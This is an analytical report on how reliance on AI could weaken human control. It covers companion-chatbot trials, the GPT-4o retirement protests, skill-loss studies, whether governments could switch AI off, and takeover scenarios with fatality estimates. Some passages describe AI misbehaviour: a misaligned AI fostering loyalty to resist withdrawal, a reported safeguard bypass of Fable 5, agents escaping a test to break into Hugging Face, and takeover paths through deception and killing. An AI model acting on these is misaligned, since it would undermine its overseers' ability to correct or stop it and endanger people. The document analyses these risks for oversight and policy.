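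In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people than lighter users, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes of these average changes, such as holidays.

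In a larger trial by AISI and the University of Oxford, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

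The researchers wanted to know whether people would keep wanting the AI even as they enjoyed it less, as can happen with gambling. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. People also felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose access. This sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. At the end, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

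By the end of the study, 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency. But that figure includes people who had talked to cold versions of the AI. They estimate that warmth produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters. Warmth brought no lasting improvement in mental health or loneliness. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm AI, and models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

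A summary of a talk by AISI's Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, calls these patterns "addiction-like". The term may be too strong, because the researchers measured mild sadness and intentions in ordinary adults, not damage to their lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a three-week trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

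Attachment doesn't seem to depend much on the AI knowing the user personally. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that giving an AI a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

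Attachment to an AI could weaken people's judgement by making them less interested in what others think. Someone who consults a flattering AI instead of friends or relatives may not hear that a plan is foolish. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, for three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

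These effects are small, and people who used the flattering AI spent as much time with others as before. Three weeks may be too short for people to drift away from their friends, or the effects may wear off as the novelty fades.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the older model for most users. After many users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Sam Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

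Lai studied 1,482 posts from the campaign's first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model, so attachment was only one reason for the protest. The posts came from just 381 accounts, which can't represent the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT.

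Some people had reasons to want GPT-4o gone. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to the model that April. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that a member of OpenAI's staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who saw users' attachment itself as a safety problem, because a model that responds well to emotions can lead its users to oppose its removal.

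OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite further protests. OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but that could have been several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The company had also used the protesters' feedback about warmth to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Users' attachment to the model helped keep it in ChatGPT for another six months and influenced its successors, but OpenAI still removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI had a replacement ready and could risk annoying a small group. The decision would have been harder if a tenth of users had felt the same way, or if a rival had offered a similar companion.

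Users' loyalty to GPT-4o did not depend on the model trying to win it. A misaligned AI could deliberately encourage such loyalty. Its developer could still withdraw the AI, but would lose more by doing so.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after the model was retired. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, reports that in October supporters were asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. One supporter compared this to handing over a finished dish without the recipe. If OpenAI agreed, people could run their own copies, and nobody could withdraw the model again. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that users complained in November about that model's retirement too.

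### Skill and effort after using AI

People can also come to rely on AI without being attached to it, because they stop practising what it does for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised trials that tested this with 1,222 people. Some participants solved problems with access to GPT-5 for about ten minutes, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

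| Trial | Solved after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the early problems, but the AI could have helped weak participants reach three. In the second trial, everyone first had to pass a short test without AI, and the difference in problems solved fell from 17 to 6 percentage points. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

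How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, although they had done about as well as the others on the first test.

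None of this shows lasting damage. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing access to the AI. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers.

A longer trial in schools, by Bastani and colleagues, found a similar effect. About 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version of the AI that guided pupils in steps largely avoided the harm. It also cites a trial in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of programming tools. These people failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they already had.

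The best-known evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI comes from doctors who look for bowel growths that can become cancer. After their hospitals introduced AI to help, the share of examinations without AI in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists serious objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not clearly fall. The drop could therefore have little to do with AI.

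### When a lost skill matters for control

Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. They point out that someone who can't navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost a skill without losing any power over their life.

To keep control over AI, the most important skills are those people need to check it or do without it. A tenant who uses AI to read rental contracts, for example, can forget some legal terms without much harm. But if they can no longer tell that a summary has left out a clause about rent increases, the AI or its owner can decide what they notice. Even then, a friend or a lawyer could catch the omission, unless they relied on the same AI.

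People also have to be willing to make an effort, because checking claims is tedious. If people who are used to instant answers give up sooner, they may accept a doubtful claim that they are able to test. The trials with fractions and reading suggest this could happen, but the participants were solving problems, not checking an AI's advice.

A more relevant trial would last six months and use decisions that people face in real life, such as choosing insurance. One group would get full answers from an AI, another would get only hints, and a third would use ordinary websites. At the end, all three would review advice with planted errors from an unfamiliar AI, and half of the errors would favour the seller. Researchers would then take AI away for a month and see how well people managed. If those who had received full answers caught fewer errors and still did worse after that month, this would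 be good evidence that reliance weakens control. If they caught up within days, they would only have been out of practice.

### Reliance as a reasonable choice

People rely on doctors, accountants and maps because these are often better than their own guesses, and the same can be true of AI. Suppose someone would get 60 out of 100 questions about their pension right, and an AI would get 90 right. If they overruled the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would still get only 60 right. If they always followed it, they would get 90, and they could do better only if they had some way of telling which of its answers were wrong.

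Some evidence suggests that current AI deserves this trust for everyday problems. In the British trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues found that only 0.09 per cent of the AI's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and their software blocked those before anyone saw them. People also don't accept all of the advice AI gives them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

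Forethought's *AI for decision advice* argues that if AI speeds up technological change, people may need to rely on its advice to understand what is happening and decide well. Someone who refused it on principle could then have less control over their life than someone who used it.

This case is strong as long as the AI's mistakes are honest. If all ten wrong answers about the pension steered the user towards funds run by the AI's owner, the user would still do better on average by following the AI, but the owner would be deciding those ten questions.

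It is also hard to tell when people choose reliance freely. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Many of them said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those are sensible reasons for choosing company, but a short trial could not show them how they would feel about their friends after three weeks of use. In the longer British trial, talking to a warm AI for a month increased people's wish for AI companionship in future, so that wish came partly from using the AI.

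Some people who rely on AI have few alternatives. In about a quarter of the conversations in which users seemed heavily dependent on Claude, the users had no working support from family, friends or professionals. AI may be the best option available to them, and taking it away could do more harm than the dependence does.

Most people's reliance on AI is easier to defend if they know its likely effects and could stop. Someone who lets AI draft their letters but still writes a few each month keeps the skill and can compare their own letters with the AI's. They can also switch to another chatbot or ask a friend for help. Changing course is much harder for a company or government that has reorganised its work around AI.

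## Whether economies and governments could still refuse AI

An institution can keep the legal right to switch off its AI after losing the practical ability to manage without it. Suppose a government office uses AI to decide 40,000 benefit claims a week. The minister may cancel the contract at any time, but if the office has no other way to decide claims, families will go without money and the minister will probably back down. Whether the office could really refuse AI depends on four things that an outsider can check:

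- *A working alternative.* The office has another way to decide claims, and someone has tried it recently.
- *Staff who know the work.* They can decide claims themselves, or at least tell whether a decision is right.
- *Money.* The office can pay for extra staff and delays until the alternative is running properly.
- *Authority.* Somebody has the power to order the stop, and the people who run the system would obey.

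An office that uses AI to decide claims might be able to replace it only with another company's AI. The office could then change suppliers every year and still be unable to decide claims without AI.

### How far AI has replaced people

Adoption figures show how many people and organisations use AI, but not what would happen if they stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower anyone.

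Adoption has gone furthest in software. By the end of March 2026, a public dataset contained 7.7 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from six AI coding agents (Hua, 2026, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*). But people were still doing much of the work. Hua cites a December 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to AI. AI has improved a lot since then, so they may now be able to hand over more.

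Dependence can grow without anyone losing a job if people stop checking what AI produces. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from developers who used Claude. The developers accepted their own changes in 95 per cent of cases, and in 90 per cent nobody else had approved the change. They typically accepted a change less than half an hour after proposing it. Many were working on their own projects, which may never have had a second reviewer. If staff at a bank or a tax office did the same, nobody there might understand the code well enough to repair it without AI.

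### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best recent test of refusal began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it.

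The US government acted after Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, though it disagreed with the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that other public models could find the same flaws.

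The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Most users switched to another AI. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, when they named it in 82 per cent of their pull requests as the model they had used. During the suspension, they named Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect, in 75 per cent.

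The change had little visible effect on their work. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5, to allow for anything else that changed in those weeks. The share of the Fable 5 users' pull requests that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points lower with Fable 5 to 4.3 points higher. These users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Once Fable 5 was back, only 27 per cent of their pull requests named it.

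The Next Web had called the downgrade significant for people who code a lot. Hua's measure could have missed such a loss, because projects already accepted more than 90 per cent of these developers' pull requests and the count does not measure quality. Still, the developers could work without Fable 5.

### What the withdrawal cost

The suspension seems to have cost Anthropic little. In a forecast updated a few days after the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch still expected Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $93 billion in May 2027, partly because its fast-growing coding product ran on models that stayed available (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026).

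The order did make bad outcomes for Anthropic look more likely. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that the company would sell shares to the public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. It also lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. These estimates of the damage to Anthropic come from one forecaster and exclude any losses to its customers.

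Fable 5 was also a small part of Anthropic's business. A month after its launch, it accounted for 6 per cent of the text that business customers processed with Anthropic's models and 11 per cent of what they spent on them, according to billing data that the investor Tunguz cites. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. The suspension is unlikely to be the main reason, because Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the first day of that quarter.

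Anthropic later told investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously harm the company's reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Why nineteen days prove little

The episode shows that a government could make a leading company withdraw its best model within hours. But it was about as easy a test as possible of whether an economy can refuse AI. The model was three days old, so nobody had had time to reorganise their work around it. Everyone could also switch to another AI, so developers didn't have to show that they could still write code unaided.

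Companies that build AI into their systems would have more trouble if it were withdrawn, partly because they may not know everywhere they use it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search for hidden uses of the two suspended models in sales platforms, customer services and software that automatically adopts the newest model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). It added that companies might need to check any replacement against privacy rules and their promises to customers. Anthropic has announced deals under which Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees and the technology firm DXC will build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

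Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 came closer to testing whether people could do without AI. A study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which Hua cites, found that the overall output of experienced software developers in Italy did not change relative to that of developers elsewhere in Europe. But ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, so these developers had been working without it until recently.

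We can learn even less from brief faults in AI services, because people can put off many tasks for a few days and some may not notice that an AI's work has got worse. Anthropic's coding product had a quality problem from 16 to 20 April 2026. Hua suggests this may have led projects to accept fewer pull requests after one model upgrade, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The benefits office shows why the length of an interruption matters. Suppose it receives 40,000 claims a week and can decide 10,000 by hand or 44,000 with AI.

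| Length of interruption | Claims left undecided | Time to clear them once the AI is back |
|---|---|---|
| One working day | 6,000 | One and a half weeks |
| One week | 30,000 | Seven and a half weeks |
| Four weeks | 120,000 | 30 weeks |

After a day without the AI, the office could apologise and catch up. After four weeks, it would need emergency payments or many temporary staff, and the minister would be under heavy pressure to turn the AI back on. If the experienced staff had left in the meantime, even 10,000 claims a week might be too many.

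The withdrawal also affected countries unequally. Companies in Europe and India lost access because of a decision in Washington that their own governments had no part in. Foreign customers might respond by choosing AI from their own countries, but Fortune (2026) observed that China has such models and Europe has "no real answer". European governments might therefore find it much harder than the US government to refuse a particular supplier.

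The order tested whether people would obey rather than whether an AI would, because Anthropic ran the models and chose to comply. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either model tried to prevent its own withdrawal. If people had already downloaded a model's weights, an order to Anthropic could not have recalled those copies.

### Who could order a stop

The Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep technology away from foreigners. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that these controls are no substitute for a legal power to stop AI. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans would have kept using both models.

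Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. Vietnam's law goes furthest in assigning responsibility for this. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension. The European Union requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who should use it or when.

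Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm. In about 80 per cent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where stopping it would have been possible, people usually lacked the legal authority in cases of economic and social harm, and the technical means in cases of physical harm or harm involving AI agents. The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often people could stop AI if they tried, because some harms are over before anyone notices them and lists of incidents leave out systems that someone stopped in time.

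Switching off an agent can require action by several organisations. Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One company runs the AI model, another runs the program that turns the model's output into actions, and the bank holds the passwords to its accounts. If the first company cuts off the model, payments the agent has already ordered may still go through. If the second shuts down the program, someone could start a copy elsewhere. The bank can block its accounts, but only if its staff know which passwords the agent has.

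In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and broken into its computers. It had no authority over the agents and did not know whose they were, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. Hugging Face could stop them because it controlled the computers under attack. A company that ran everything through one supplier's AI might not have that control.

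Even clear authority and a working switch are useless if nobody acts. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. The man died ten days later. Officials who could stop an AI system might hesitate longer, because the danger would be less obvious and stopping it could be very expensive.

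### What it takes to survive a stop

Societies have managed long interruptions to important technology. In March 2019, after two crashes, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. The US regulator did not lift its ban until November 2020. Airlines could cope because they had other aircraft and pilots who could fly them. The regulator also required new software, new training and approval of the repairs before the planes could return.

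Halting an industry can damage the economy even when the law allows it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, and the government issued another with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs. Drilling rigs left the region, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself may have caused some of this damage, but the case shows why a government might hesitate to halt an industry that employs many of its voters.

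Stopping a system can also be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and as the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. An AI that balanced a power grid or scheduled ambulances might be just as unsafe to switch off suddenly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

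Refusal can be partial, which makes it easier. When US regulators recalled two million Teslas over a self-steering feature in 2023, the company added warnings and restrictions through a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. The benefits office could let AI sort documents while people made the decisions, as long as it still had staff who knew how to make them.

### Whether political resistance has reversed anything

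Jedlička expects people to push back before they become too dependent to do so. Authorities have already forced some organisations to give up AI:

- In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Business Standard.
- In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a court order that barred it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It also had to delete the models it had built from customers' images.
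- In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

In each case the authorities took away one supplier or one use. Federal agencies could turn to other AI companies, and shops had guards and cameras long before facial recognition. These examples support the view that people can still refuse AI where they have kept an alternative, but none reduced a whole economy's reliance on AI.

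Broader efforts have produced more promises than reversals. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to slow automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks on what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement on safety controls, but it is voluntary and doesn't mention halting an AI system. Perez notes that proposals to slow development also don't settle how to stop systems already in use.

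The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It has not become law. Twelve US states passed laws on companion chatbots over 18 months. These laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the chatbot to end a conversation.

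AI companies may themselves find it hard to do without AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing says the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down on its own. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure. OpenAI did hold back a model called Astra in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but development continued.

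### Signs that control is slipping

Governments could look for signs of a loss of control before a crisis reveals it. Some signs are economic, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence when institutions stop needing their work and taxes. Other signs show directly whether an institution could manage without AI.

| Indicator | Worrying change | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
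| Wages as a share of national income | A long fall, fastest in industries that use the most AI | Rents or oil profits have risen |
| Taxes on wages as a share of public revenue | A fall while payments from AI companies rise | The government has cut income tax |
| Results of practice shutdowns | Services recover more slowly each year, or stop practising | Demand for the service has grown |
| Staff who can do essential work unaided | Too few to run a basic service | The service needs less work than before |
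| Errors that human reviewers catch | Reviewers approve more of the errors that inspectors plant | The planted errors have become subtler |
| Time needed to change AI supplier | It grows from weeks to years | Security checks have become stricter |

The economic indicators would probably change late. A country could lose most of its trained tax inspectors long before its income from wage taxes fell. The time needed to switch AI suppliers could give an earlier warning, especially if Tunguz is right that companies will concentrate their spending on one or two suppliers.

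Practice shutdowns would be the most direct test. Once a year, a tax office could stop using all AI on a randomly chosen tenth of its cases for a month, without warning the staff. It would record how many cases the staff finished, how many mistakes they made and how much the extra work cost. For another tenth, it would replace its usual AI with a rival's. Staff would handle urgent cases as usual to avoid serious harm.

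If the office coped in both groups, it could still refuse AI. If it coped only with the rival's AI, it could refuse its supplier but not AI itself. Testing a tenth of cases would be easier than testing all of them, because the office could move its best people to the cases without AI. To find out whether it could manage a complete shutdown, it would also have to count how many such people it had.

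## Whether such control would stay non-violent

An AI could gain control without hurting anyone, then kill people once it no longer needed them. Writers on this question mostly imagine a *takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems end up with nearly all the power. They disagree widely about how many people would survive one.

### Why an AI might leave people alive

An AI that had won power through officials, investors and workers would depend on their cooperation until machines could replace them. If it attacked them, it would lose allies and might provoke others to fight back. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that people would have AI systems of their own and could side with one powerful AI against another. An AI might therefore get more from people by trading with them than by using force.

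This protection might not last. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are capable enough to control people but still benefit from their work. An AI that had advanced beyond needing that work would have no practical reason to keep people alive, but also no reason to exploit them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay, points out that farm animals suffer because people have a use for them. The essay predicts that people would live comfortably but without power under a superintelligence if it cared about them even slightly.

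An AI that cared only slightly about people might still spare them, because it would give up very little by doing so. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes this case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt expects that an AI with full control would want to expand its industry, on Earth and then far beyond it. Keeping people alive would probably delay this by less than a month. Because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, a delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually use, but probably by less than a billionth.

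Christiano made a similar argument in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He noted that most societies would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on protecting nature or on respecting gods they doubt exist. An AI might pick up some concern for people from its training, or it might spare them because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so.

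### Why it might kill them

Soares gives one reason an AI might kill people even if they are weak. Having built one superintelligence, people could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Killing them could be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that an AI could assign several AI guards to every person. That is plausible for an AI with an overwhelming lead, but one only slightly ahead might not risk leaving people alive.

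Christiano thinks people would most likely die because of a conflict between powerful AI systems. The AI systems as a group would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but a single system that fell a few days behind a rival could lose much of its share. A fairly weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, then carry out the threats. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger proportion of people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise.

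An AI that took power by persuading people or making them dependent on it could avoid many of these deaths, since it would have fewer people to defeat. But this would not protect anyone from what it did afterwards. For example, it could run industry on a scale that overheats the planet or uses up the land and water people need.

Yudkowsky considers an even larger project in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), in which an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth warm, the AI would have to leave a gap and give up about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to pay. People might not be able to trade their work for the sunlight, because the AI might produce more with that light than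 they would. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

Rich people do give money away, and Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault would pay if he wanted to. He claims only that Arnault's wealth is not a reason to expect it. So the fact that sparing people would take few resources helps them only if the AI cares about them or has something to gain from their survival.

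### Hunger that nobody intends

On the gradual path, where people lose economic power as AI replaces their work, they could die even if no one wanted them dead. In what Bales calls incapacitation, AI systems could leave people unable to get food and shelter just by acquiring land and other scarce resources.

Suppose the residents of a city live on a public payment of $1,000 a month, and food and rent cost them $800. AI companies then outbid farmers for land and households for electricity, which raises the cost of living to $1,200. The government would need to tax the companies to raise the payment, and by then they might be powerful enough to refuse.

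Such control could cause terrible hardship, but extinction would take much more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live in many places and circumstances and can adapt. Feeding them would be cheap for anyone who controlled an advanced economy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need roughly 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, but a few generous owners or AI systems might still afford it.

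Fierce competition, as in Critch's story of automated companies, could still stop AIs that care slightly about people from sparing them. Greenblatt lists such competition as one way that slight concern could fail to protect people.

### Estimates that separate takeover from death

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent. He gave a further 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, within ten years of AI making human work obsolete. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period at 46 per cent, so most people would still be alive in more than half of these bad futures.

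These are one person's judgements, and Christiano warned that he might say 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 the next, and that he had thought about most of these questions only in passing. His view that many people would survive rests mainly on the idea that AI systems would care about them a little.

Greenblatt's estimates start from the assumption that a takeover has happened. On average, about half of all living people would die, and there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction:

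| Cause of death | Wider harm | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The three chances of extinction add up to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average share of people who die across all takeovers is roughly half.

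The figure for industry rests on two further guesses. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a reason isn't enough. Together these give about a 70 per cent chance that slight concern saves people from industrial expansion. Greenblatt then lowers the estimate of the danger somewhat, because the AI might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly.

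Nobody has data to check these numbers, and Greenblatt's have changed. In the comments on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about a third, and later to 20 per cent.

Greenblatt's definitions also matter for an AI that gains control through influence. The estimates leave out cases in which AI systems acquire power by trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deal. This excludes an AI that became indispensable by selling useful services honestly, but not one that deceived its way to power. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent into someone very different, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. Some of the "deaths" in the estimate would therefore leave the body alive and under complete control.

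### Would slight concern really save people?

The estimates depend most on how likely an AI is to care about people at all. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put this at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. The reader gave only a 1 per cent chance that training would produce the right kind of concern, reasoning that developers who could achieve this would probably have prevented the takeover too. If Greenblatt's 85 per cent is replaced with 15 and everything else stays the same, the chance that slight concern saves people from industrial expansion falls from about 70 per cent to about 12.

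Even an AI that cared about people might decide that keeping them alive would take too many resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion, so leaving people even a billionth of them would mean giving up four galaxies, each with a vast number of stars. An AI that valued the last four galaxies as much as the first four would spare people only if it valued them more than everything it could make from those stars. Slight concern for people would be enough only if each extra galaxy mattered less to the AI than the one before, or if it set aside a small share of its resources for each thing it cared about.

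In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care about people in a way that did them little good. It might preserve people but alter them to suit its taste, much as people who love nature might remove the parasites from it. It might hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might grant every wish, so that everyone would die the first time someone wished for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that getting an AI to care in the right way, even slightly, is a narrow target that developers are unlikely to hit.

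This is a good reason to doubt that survivors would be happy but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since people go on living in several of these examples. Soares is also less certain than the book's title suggests. In reply to Christiano, he said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future, perhaps in an "alien zoo". He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but expected it to build an improved copy of them, which he would not count as survival.

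If an AI gained control through influence, the danger of mass death would probably be lowest while it still needed people. Once it no longer needed them, their survival would depend on what it cared about. If it had deceived people to gain power, they would have little reason to trust what it had told them about its values.

### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Some philosophers would count a permanent loss of control as one of the worst things that could happen, even if nobody died. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and also events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of intelligent life from Earth to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord likewise defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice* (2020), he gives three forms it could take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation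 never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues but has little or no value.

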